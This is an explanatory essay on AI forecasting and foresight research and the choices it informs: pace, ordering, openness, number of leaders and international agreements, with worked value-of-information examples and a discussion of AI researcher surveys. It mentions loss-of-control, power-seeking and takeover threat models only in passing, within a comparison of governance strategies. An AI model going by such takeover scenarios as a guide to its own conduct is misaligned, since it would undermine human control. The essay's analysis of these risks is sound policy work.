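# Forecasting and foresight research as a guide to safer paths through transformative AI

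## What foresight research on AI is and which choices it is meant to inform

Foresight research on artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how the technology could develop over the coming years and decades, and how it could affect the societies that use it. Researchers estimate probabilities, write accounts of possible futures, run role-playing games and track what AI systems can do. Their work is mainly for governments, AI companies and research funders, who have to make decisions before they know how AI will develop. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveyed the available tools and found none that reliably predicts the future of AI. Avin argues that they are still useful because they widen the range of futures people consider, so that fewer come as a surprise, and give people a common language for arguing about which futures to aim for.

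Much of the work concerns *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, then its head, defined it in 2016 by its effect on society and left open what the system would be like. An AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some epoch-making technology, or if it could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. Sufficiently powerful AI surveillance or weapons might also qualify. None of these systems has to match people at everything, which is the usual test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or far exceed them in virtually every field, which is the definition of *superintelligence*.

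Muehlhauser wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* because readers kept underestimating how large a change the term refers to. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the shift that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than anything around the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise distinguishes change on that scale from what consultants mean when they talk about AI transforming business.

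### Terms

A *trajectory* is how fast, in what order, by whom and under what rules AI is developed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, describes three possibilities for the pace of progress up to 2030. Progress could stall for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically because AI starts to accelerate AI research.

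A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that someone can later score. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A single forecast like this reveals little about the forecaster. Even if the chance was exactly 10%, 2036 would pass without transformative AI nine times in ten, and "at least 10%" is harder to test because it also allows any higher probability. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, which can be checked for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many AI milestones a 70% chance, about 70% of them arrive on time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the AGI field still lacks the resolved forecasts it would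 need for this check.

A *scenario* is a detailed account of one possible future, with or without a probability attached. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional AI company to two different endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five futures, including one in which capabilities level off.

A *conditional forecast* states what will happen if a given event occurs or if governments adopt a given policy. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, predicts what would happen if the world followed its plan, but does not predict that the world will follow it. Decision-makers most want this kind of forecast, because they can't tell from a 20% chance of disaster alone which action would lower it. However, nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true.

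### The choices

Five choices recur in this literature: how fast to develop AI, in what order to build its capabilities, how open to be about the research, how many actors should lead, and whether to seek an international agreement. *AI 2040* takes a position on all five, so it is a convenient example.

The plan slows AI development, delaying superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project explained when announcing it that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030 in the scenario. The plan also changes the order of development by keeping AI near human level for a long stretch, so that people have years to work with such systems before stronger ones exist. It calls for a very high degree of openness. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, asked AI companies for transparency about "everything but the model weights" (the learned numbers that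 make up a trained model). Outsiders could then check the companies' safety work. One worry is that nobody can unpublish research, so a mistake about openness would be hard to reverse.

The plan would also let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, because its authors fear that whoever controlled the only superintelligent systems, even for some months, could more or less take over the world. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that once many parties share a technology, it becomes extremely hard to stop it spreading further. Which danger is worse depends partly on how AI development unfolds, and in particular on how large a lead the front-runner would have.

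In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. A columnist at Semafor thought this read a bit like a fairy tale, with leaders suddenly setting aside politics and greed. In the Axios interview, the authors replied that it is still good to recommend the right thing to people who will probably not listen. That is a fair defence of recommending a deal, but it doesn't make the deal more likely.

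Forecasts alone do not settle these choices. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept identical forecasts and still choose differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently and have different options. How much a better forecast would improve either person's decision (its *value of information*) is a separate question.

### Differential technology development

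Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that for the worst technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore recommended trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He called this differential technological development, now more commonly known as *differential technology development*.

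Bostrom applied the principle of getting the order right to AI and concluded that superintelligence should come early. He reasoned that its dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could help with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. *AI 2040* recommends delay out of the same concern for survival. The two disagree about what the waiting time is worth. Delay looks good if researchers can use an extra decade to make AI safer, but much worse if they can't or if other catastrophes are likely in the meantime. The principle can't settle the question without estimates of how much safer AI would become and how likely those catastrophes are.

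Bostrom thought bans were especially easy to evade for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large plants. The most advanced AI currently needs large plants, and companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Slowing its development may therefore be more feasible than his general argument suggests, at least for as long as it needs such plants.

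Twenty years later, in *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) brought the idea closer to a policy tool. Their model case is climate change, where governments pushed low-emission energy ahead of the technologies it replaces. They sort the technologies worth advancing by how they reduce risk. Safety technologies, such as a method for detecting deception in an AI model, make the risky technology itself less dangerous. Defensive technologies protect against its effects without changing it. For example, software can find and patch security holes before AI-assisted attackers reach them. Substitutes deliver similar benefits with less risk, as a narrow system for designing drugs might if used instead of a general-purpose agent.

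The approach works only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and can change its timing relative to others. Sandbrink et al. found both "sometimes viable", which is a modest claim. Foresight research addresses the first requirement. The journal version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the argument but changes the approach's name. Bostrom had also broadened the idea in 2019, adding that it matters who develops a technology and in what context (quoted in Wen, 2024). This brings in the choice about how many actors should lead.

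### The Collingridge dilemma

The effects of a technology are hardest to anticipate when doing so would be most useful. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of this problem in 1980. While a technology is new and still easy to change, people do not know enough about its harms to justify interfering. By the time the harms are clear, firms and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

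Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge wanted decisions that people can correct, although a quick reading of the *Collingridge dilemma* suggests that better forecasting would solve it by supplying the knowledge early. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and favouring technologies in which mistakes are found quickly and cost little to fix. He also saw that a forecast can help make itself true. Energy planners expected demand to grow and built supply to match, and consumers then used more.

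The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma would suggest. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson distinguished whether societies understood a risk from whether they had the means to control it. They understood the rare disasters in nuclear power and civil aviation poorly but controlled them well, because a fairly small number of competent operators built in many layers of precaution. Parson put AI among the hard cases, as a loose bundle of capabilities under one name, with risks that depend heavily on how people use them. That seems right for AI in everyday use, but training the most advanced models looks more like running a nuclear plant, because few organisations do it and they need huge facilities.

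Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, but acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The second risk distinguishes this dilemma from Collingridge's. Lawyers add the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions are inherently slow compared with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this idea to the large number of AI policy proposals.

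As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI, so it is already hard to change, yet its most serious effects are still in dispute. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is a large jump even though "often" is a looser standard than "reliably". In 2025, AI systems earned gold-medal scores on school olympiad problems, and their successors now solve famous open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues proposed that planners should drop their assumptions of slow progress if AI could complete multiweek software projects alone, or if it had substantially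 automated more than half of AI research. Neither event looks remote any more, and methods for controlling such systems remain imperfect.

### Where the field came from

Foresight as a profession grew out of the Cold War. At RAND, a research organisation that began by advising the US Air Force, Herman Kahn and his colleagues spent the 1950s writing scenarios of how a nuclear war might start and unfold, because nobody had data on one. Others at RAND developed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own. Scenario work then moved into business. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's planning team at the oil company Shell asked its managers to think through a sharp rise in the oil price, which happened in 1973.

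The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how accurate predictions turned out to be. From the 1980s he collected tens of thousands of predictions from political experts, and found that simple statistical rules did better than most of the experts. Between 2011 and 2015 his team won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The team's best members became known as *superforecasters*. They were generalists with a measured record of accuracy, mostly on political and economic questions no more than a year or so ahead. Forecasts about AI covered much longer periods, but the two kinds of work were soon connected, as Open Philanthropy was already funding Tetlock when it published its 2016 forecast.

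Several groups now work on AI in particular:

- AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when they expect machines to match human abilities.
- Epoch AI compiles data on the computing power, money and training data that go into AI models, and projects the trends.
- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI agents and estimates their *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a given success rate.
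- The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, collects probabilities from panels of experts and superforecasters.
- The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit under Kokotajlo, writes detailed scenarios and builds models of AI timelines.

RAND has also returned to the subject, with a 2026 review of AGI forecasting by Sarma and his colleagues. Large language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed the work and checked and revised the text.

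## The argument that knowing likely trajectories leads to safer choices

The argument for foresight research on AI starts with a claim about the technology and ends with a claim about the people who govern it. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Several trajectories are still open, and people's choices affect which one AI development follows.
2. Some of these trajectories are more dangerous than others.
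3. Which one is safest depends on facts that nobody knows yet.
4. Research can reveal those facts while there is still time to choose.
5. The people who choose will act on what researchers find.

Foresight research makes a catastrophe less likely if all five claims are true, but it probably won't make anyone safer if even one of them is false.

### Whether there is a choice to make

Attempts to slow AI development have had little success. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months, but no pause followed. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), describes every effort to slow development so far as a failure. It adds that even the industry leaders who now favour slowing down when safety testing falls behind have not asked for a complete freeze. But companies that received the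 2023 request had no way to check that their competitors would pause too. Governments have not yet tried a verified agreement, which would include such checks.

Countries have sometimes given up dangerous technologies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the treaty banning biological weapons and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. MIRI admits that the parallels are imperfect, because AI will probably be extremely useful to armies and businesses before its development would have to stop. In July 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord gave the podcast host Rob Wiblin an example that involved no inspectors. Around 1900, intellectuals of all kinds expected people to redesign future generations as soon as they knew how. People now know a good deal about how to do this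 but don't, largely because they came to think it wrong. The comparison is encouraging, but unlike AI, redesigning people never had a large industry that depended on it.

People already have some choice over the order in which AI capabilities arrive, but a choice over the overall speed of progress depends on cooperation that has yet to happen. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) thought that less profitable tools, such as systems for checking compliance with treaties, could arrive many months or even years earlier if someone assembled the training data or designed good tests for them. Neither step requires a rival's consent. They found it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades, since companies will build whatever pays. But while AI is improving quickly, a few months could decide whether a protective tool is ready before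 the danger it protects against.

### Safer for whom

People disagree about which harms to count when comparing the dangers of different trajectories. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) counts only existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. Its author guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing one, and that each extra year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On these figures, delay reduces the total risk unless other existential risks together add more than one point a year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards add about 0.0001 points a year, and nuclear war about 0.001. Only new technologies such as engineered pathogens could plausibly add enough to outweigh the benefit of delay. The author called the estimates very uncertain and hoped they were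 right to within a factor of ten. That would be accurate enough to rule out natural hazards and nuclear war as reasons against delay, but not engineered pathogens.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimated that people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence went well, he assumed, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Judged by expected years of life, launching it immediately therefore beats never launching it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. When Bostrom allowed for waiting while safety improved, the best delay was usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk was very high and safety work was slow.

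He deliberately left future generations out of this calculation. Someone who includes them could accept all his facts about AI and still want to wait much longer, so which trajectory is "safer" depends partly on whose losses are counted.

### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky explained why good intentions are not enough in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. He contrasted two views of the arrival of transformative AI. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building it too fast or too carelessly, so people should improve trust between the major powers and discourage a rush of money into AI research. In the "competition" frame, the main question is which governments and companies get there first, so people should help the ones they trust move faster.

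An action that helps under one frame can do harm under the other. Helping a responsible AI company grow might be among the best uses of a donor's money in the competition frame, but in the caution frame it adds another fast-moving competitor to an already dangerous race. The frames also conflict on foreign policy, where people in the competition frame often favour confrontation and people in the caution frame want cooperation.

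Which frame fits better depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI can probably make it do what they want, so it matters a great deal who they are. The builder's identity matters much less if alignment is very hard, because nobody will control the result. Karnofsky pointed to an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the danger from alignment failures ranged from under 5% to over 95%. He took both frames seriously but worried that people would favor the competition frame by default, because backing one's own side is more exciting and often more lucrative, and because people tend to be overconfident about which side is the good one.

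Each frame can support more than one policy. Karnofsky noted that a cautious person might want haste now so that one country gains a clear lead and has room to slow down later. That plan makes sense only if the lead is large enough and the leader does slow down, and both of these are also unknown.

Plenty of useful work doesn't depend on knowing the likely trajectory of AI. Karnofsky's own list included alignment research and efforts to make governments wiser. In an October 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said the field had moved from theorising to concrete jobs for people with almost any skill. An engineer can test a model for deception without a forecast. The premise that the safest path depends on unknown facts holds mainly for the big choices about how fast to go and who should lead, where a mistake would also be hardest to undo.

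### What a study is worth

Decision theory offers a way to put a number on the benefit of finding out. Let $R(a,s)$ be the risk of catastrophe if people choose strategy $a$ and the world turns out to be in state $s$. A study produces a finding $x$, which changes how likely each state seems. The value of information is

$$\text{VOI} = \min_a \sum_s P(s)\,R(a,s) \;-\; \sum_x P(x)\,\min_a \sum_s P(s\mid x)\,R(a,s).$$

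The first term is the risk of the best strategy given what people believe now. The second is the average risk if they see the finding, revise their beliefs and then choose a strategy.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 40% chance of being rapid and a 60% chance of being gradual. Under Strategy A, an international agreement slows the most advanced AI development. Under Strategy B, developers deploy new systems and fix their problems step by step, which works well if takeoff is gradual but leaves too little time if it is rapid.

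| Strategy | Risk if takeoff is rapid (40%) | Risk if takeoff is gradual (60%) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow the frontier by agreement | 10% | 8% | 8.8% |
| B: deploy and fix step by step | 25% | 3% | 11.8% |

Without research, A is the better choice, with a risk of 8.8%. With perfect knowledge, people would choose A for a rapid takeoff and B for a gradual one. The risk would then be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 3% = 5.8%, which is 3 percentage points lower.

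Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study correctly predicts whether takeoff will be rapid or gradual 80% of the time, and people follow it. If takeoff is rapid, they have an 80% chance of choosing A and a 20% chance of choosing B, for an average risk of 13%. If it is gradual, the average risk is 4%. Weighting these by 0.4 and 0.6 gives 7.6%. The study therefore lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, less than half the reduction from perfect knowledge.

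In this example, a study that is right 60% of the time doesn't reduce the risk, because A is the better choice whatever the study predicts. A beats B whenever the chance of a rapid takeoff is above 25%. A prediction of "gradual" lowers that chance only from 40% to about 31%, and a prediction of "rapid" raises it. To be useful, the study must be right more than two-thirds of the time, since at exactly two-thirds a prediction of "gradual" lowers the chance to 25%. Above that threshold, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers the risk by 0.09 percentage points.

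The weaker study could even do harm. If people overrated it and did what it suggested, the average risk would be 9.4%, which is higher than if nobody had commissioned it. Besides an accurate forecast, users therefore need a good estimate of its accuracy, which is hard to get for AI forecasts because so few have resolved.

A forecast has value only if it can change a choice, which is a stricter test than whether it changes anyone's mind. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more common measure, under which evidence is valuable to the extent that it is expected to reduce uncertainty about some larger question. The study with 60% accuracy has some value by that measure because it shifts beliefs about takeoff, but it doesn't shift them enough to change the choice between A and B.

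The example also assumes that someone can give a single figure for the chance of a rapid takeoff. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and much less from randomness. It compares this to rolling a die that has a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and no single figure captures that. The value-of-information test can handle ranges to some extent. If experts put the chance of a rapid takeoff between 30% and 60%, A is the better choice anywhere in that range. A range of 10% to 60% includes the 25% threshold, so narrowing it could change the decision.

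### Learning the facts in time

The best direct measurement of how much people could learn before they have to choose is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group finished with a median estimate of 20%, and the sceptics with 0.12%. One of the best questions they found could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

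That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a few years of evidence will produce agreement. But it comes from 22 people guessing how they would react to future news, and governments can act without everyone agreeing. A small change in belief can be enough to change the choice of a decision-maker who is already close to switching.

Some of the most informative evidence may also come too late. *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, drew on interviews with 24 experts and forecasters to find better questions about the risk of extinction from AI. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. Those due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. But the highest-rated question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response, and it would be better to choose a strategy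 before learning the answer.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues more generally that even indirect evidence about the danger usually requires someone to build powerful AI, which adds to the danger if it is real. The problem is less severe where weaker systems show early signs of the dangerous behaviour. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 study were largely unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their estimates. It remains uncertain how much the behaviour of today's systems reveals about much stronger ones.

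Karnofsky proposed a way to plan without waiting for the evidence, which he called *nearcasting* after the "nowcasts" that estimate who would win an election held today. A nearcaster assumes that transformative AI will arrive in a world otherwise much like the present one, for instance because companies build it soon with roughly their current methods, and asks what people should do. In his example, a fictional company called Magma has good reason to think it could build such a system within about a year. Magma trains its AI by having people rate what it does, and it can delay a release for 6 to 24 months without a less careful competitor overtaking it. Karnofsky could then ask how Magma should use those months to make the system safer and when it should deploy it.

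Karnofsky gave three reasons for nearcasting. A concrete situation is easier to think about, and planners can later adjust their conclusions for ways the future is likely to differ. People would also have the least time to react if AI arrived early, so advance thinking would help most in that case. And planners can repeat the exercise as the world changes and see whether their advice changes too, which provides a little feedback in a field that has almost none. He accepted that nobody should trust a nearcast as much as good natural science, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight.

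A less obvious drawback of nearcasting is that it assumes a rapid takeoff. As Karnofsky himself pointed out, takeoff must be rapid if transformative AI is a year away and the world has hardly changed. In the worked example, a nearcaster looks only at the "rapid" column, where A is always the better choice. Nearcasting is therefore a good way to prepare for a sudden arrival but a poor way to decide between A and B, because that decision depends on whether takeoff will be rapid. Much other advance planning makes the same assumption. In *Holden Karnofsky’s four part playbook for dealing with AI*, a 2023 interview, he said that much of the case for such planning relies on the theory that things could move far faster than anyone expects.

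In his interview with Wiblin, Ord advised hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI without overcommitting to it. His median date was 2038, but he couldn't rule out arrival in nine months. He wanted different people to specialise in different time frames, so that some prepare for next year while others build treaties and institutions that will take a decade.

### Whether anyone acts on it

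A study lowers risk only if decision-makers act on it, so a funder should multiply its value by the chance that they will. If there is a one-in-four chance that the government follows the 80%-accurate study, the expected benefit falls from 1.2 percentage points to 0.3. In the example, the government would choose A without the study, so only the answer "gradual" would change its decision. The funder therefore needs to estimate how likely officials planning a slowdown are to call it off when told that takeoff will be gradual.

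The calculation also assumes that the government starts with the best strategy available on present knowledge. If it is instead drifting into B, with an average risk of 11.8%, persuading it to switch to A would lower the risk by 3 percentage points without any new research. A government that already favours A would get the same reduction from perfect knowledge of takeoff speed. Where people are ignoring what is already known, persuasion can therefore be a better use of effort than further research.

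Information never makes the expected result worse for a single decision-maker who uses it properly, but it can when there are rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If a loss of control looks bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, both states pause out of self-interest. If it looks less bad, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how certain both states are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

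In a model of two states deciding whether to race to build superintelligence, with one fixed level of risk for racing, more certainty encouraged racing because the leader became confident of winning and the state behind became desperate to catch up. Moderate uncertainty widened the range of conditions in which a pause was rational. A forecast that superintelligence is definitely within reach could therefore speed up a race even if it is correct. Evidence that such systems are hard to control would slow the race by making each state expect more harm. The model is simple, but it gives forecasters a reason to consider who will read their work, since publishing an arrival date without any findings about danger could be worse than publishing nothing.

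### Which questions could change the choice

MIRI's agenda lists about 400 research questions, so researchers need a way to choose among them. The test from the worked example is whether a plausible answer would change what someone does and could come in time to do so. The results are quite different for questions about when transformative AI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, how hard alignment is, and how easy it would be to verify an international agreement.

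The arrival date gets the most public attention, but it helps less than one might expect in choosing between strategies. The table of risks for A and B does not include it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the worried participants and the sceptics gave almost the same chance (88% and 90%) that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, yet their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than 100. The two groups did give very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future (medians of 2045 and 2450), so some kinds of date matter more than others.

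Dates matter much more for deciding which projects can produce results in time. Ord gave the example of building a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless to start with two years left but might be the most important thing to do with ten. An early date could also rule out strategy A if governments could not negotiate an agreement before then. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that most research has treated the date as a fixed moment to predict, although it depends partly on what people decide.

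Takeoff speed passes the test in the worked example because the example was built around it. The reasoning also applies to the real world, because fixing problems step by step requires time between steps. But researchers have to specify what is taking off. Ord thought that even a brilliant new system would resemble an exceptional graduate, and might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform like a senior professional. A rapid takeoff in intelligence could therefore come with a slower one in economic effects. That delay would ease concerns about jobs somewhat, but it would be less reassuring about a system that can break into computers on its first day.

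The difficulty of alignment could change the choice most. The choice between Karnofsky's two frames largely depends on it, and so do Bostrom's results on timing. In his model, a low initial risk usually means launching as soon as possible. When the risk is higher, the best delay depends on the rate of safety progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. Intermediate rates justify the longest waits. If progress is very slow, waiting gains too little to be worth the deaths in the meantime, unless the risk is extremely high and there is almost no progress, in which case it is best never to launch. Planners therefore need to know both how hard alignment is and how quickly more time would make it easier.

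Unfortunately, evidence on this question is also the slowest to arrive and the least likely to persuade everyone. In the 2023 study, the worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A breakthrough in alignment theory could therefore reassure the worried group without changing the sceptics' views.

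Whether countries can verify an agreement deserves more attention than it gets. The risks given for A in the example hold only if everyone complies. If, again for illustration, the risk rises to 20% when a rival cheats, A is better than B only while the chance of cheating is below about 27%, so a study of verification could easily reverse the choice. Researchers can start that study now, without waiting for more powerful AI. They can also change the answer by inventing new methods of inspection, whereas forecasting the speed of takeoff does nothing to slow it.

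Ord's favourite precedent for verification is from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to show each other that they had destroyed some of their bombers. Someone thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Ord suggested that countries might one day destroy AI chips in matching numbers, and complained that many people who call verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes such a deal between the United States and China, warns that some possible developments in AI would rule out reliable monitoring, so a deal that relies on it would have to come first.

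AI systems might eventually help pick good questions. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to propose questions whose answers would move the odds on 293 prediction-market topics. The best models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. But scores were closely correlated with the models' general ability, and companies have since released stronger models, so this weakness may not last.

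### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* shows how much a preferred path can depend on such facts. MIRI compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rated the risk in each. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide and eventually do so, perhaps for decades. In "US National Project", the US government races ahead and tries to control AI worldwide. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue to develop AI with little interference. In "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers hold each other back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. The last column summarises the conditions MIRI discusses.

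| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime | Main conditions for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Countries agree and can verify compliance |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | The US keeps a large lead and solves alignment |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium | Defences keep up with new weapons |
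| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Rivals can see and disrupt each other's projects |

MIRI prefers the halt, mainly because it expects alignment to be very hard. It writes that a national project would produce an aligned superintelligence only "miraculously". A reader who thinks alignment is easy would change the national project's first rating from high to low, but its ratings for war and for a lasting bad regime would stay high. To prefer the national project, that reader would also have to believe that the United States could keep its lead without provoking an attack and would not abuse its power afterwards.

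Verification matters just as much, because a halt may let whoever cheats take the lead if countries can't detect secret projects. Threat of Sabotage, which might seem the natural fallback, also depends on rivals seeing into each other's projects. Both could fail if advanced AI no longer needed data centres too large to hide. MIRI includes the trend in computing requirements among its most important questions, and it belongs there because the answer could change which path countries choose.

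The ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and they are not made on quite the same basis. The halt's low ratings describe what would happen if countries achieved it, and the difficulty of achieving it is listed separately as a drawback. The national project's high ratings seem to include the many ways it could go wrong. Someone deciding whether to *attempt* a halt would need to know how likely the attempt is to succeed, and what would happen if it collapsed halfway while some countries were still building AI.

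For now, MIRI wants governments to build the off switch, meaning the laws, monitoring and institutions they would need to stop dangerous development, and to decide later whether to use it. It concedes that a government could abuse these powers, and hopes that joint enforcement would limit the danger. An off switch would also make foresight research more valuable. In the worked example, a government with no way of reaching an agreement can only choose strategy B, and even perfect knowledge of takeoff speed would not lower its risk below 11.8%.

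## Estimating what is likely: surveys, forecasting panels and quantitative models

The choice between strategies A and B depended on one number, the chance of a rapid takeoff. Some researchers think anyone making such a choice should write the number down, because they are relying on one whether they admit it or not. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argued for this in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. He had noticed that congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are big enough to matter, but hardly anyone there says how big. His institute therefore records the beliefs of experts and of forecasters with good records. "They might both be wrong, but we can at least start from here," he said. Someone who is much less worried than the experts can then say so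 and explain what they think the experts have missed. Karger's model is inflation forecasting. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about the US economy since the 1960s, and central bankers follow the answers closely.

The AI Futures Project publishes a model of its own beliefs online, lets readers enter their own numbers, and revises its forecast dates several times a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's predictions with what happened and found that the median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research.

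A stated probability is easier to correct than a phrase like "serious risk". But people can give a precise number when they know very little, so anyone using the number has to look at how it was produced.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of people who work on AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest one it has published in full, which 2,778 people answered in October 2023. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, but Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one in early 2026.

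All the respondents had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. Grace and her co-authors describe them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". To find out when respondents expected a milestone, the researchers asked half of them for the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which need not be the year that the middle respondent would name. Both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

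The most quoted result is about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, 1,714 respondents gave it a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another question was about *full automation of labor*, meaning that machines can perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 774 people who answered it gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

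These median dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. That can't be the whole explanation, because both questions included an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption.

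Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to differences in how they asked the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may well have pushed their dates back, since they had just been thinking about the hardest job to automate. Smaller changes of wording also affected the answers. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when people gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

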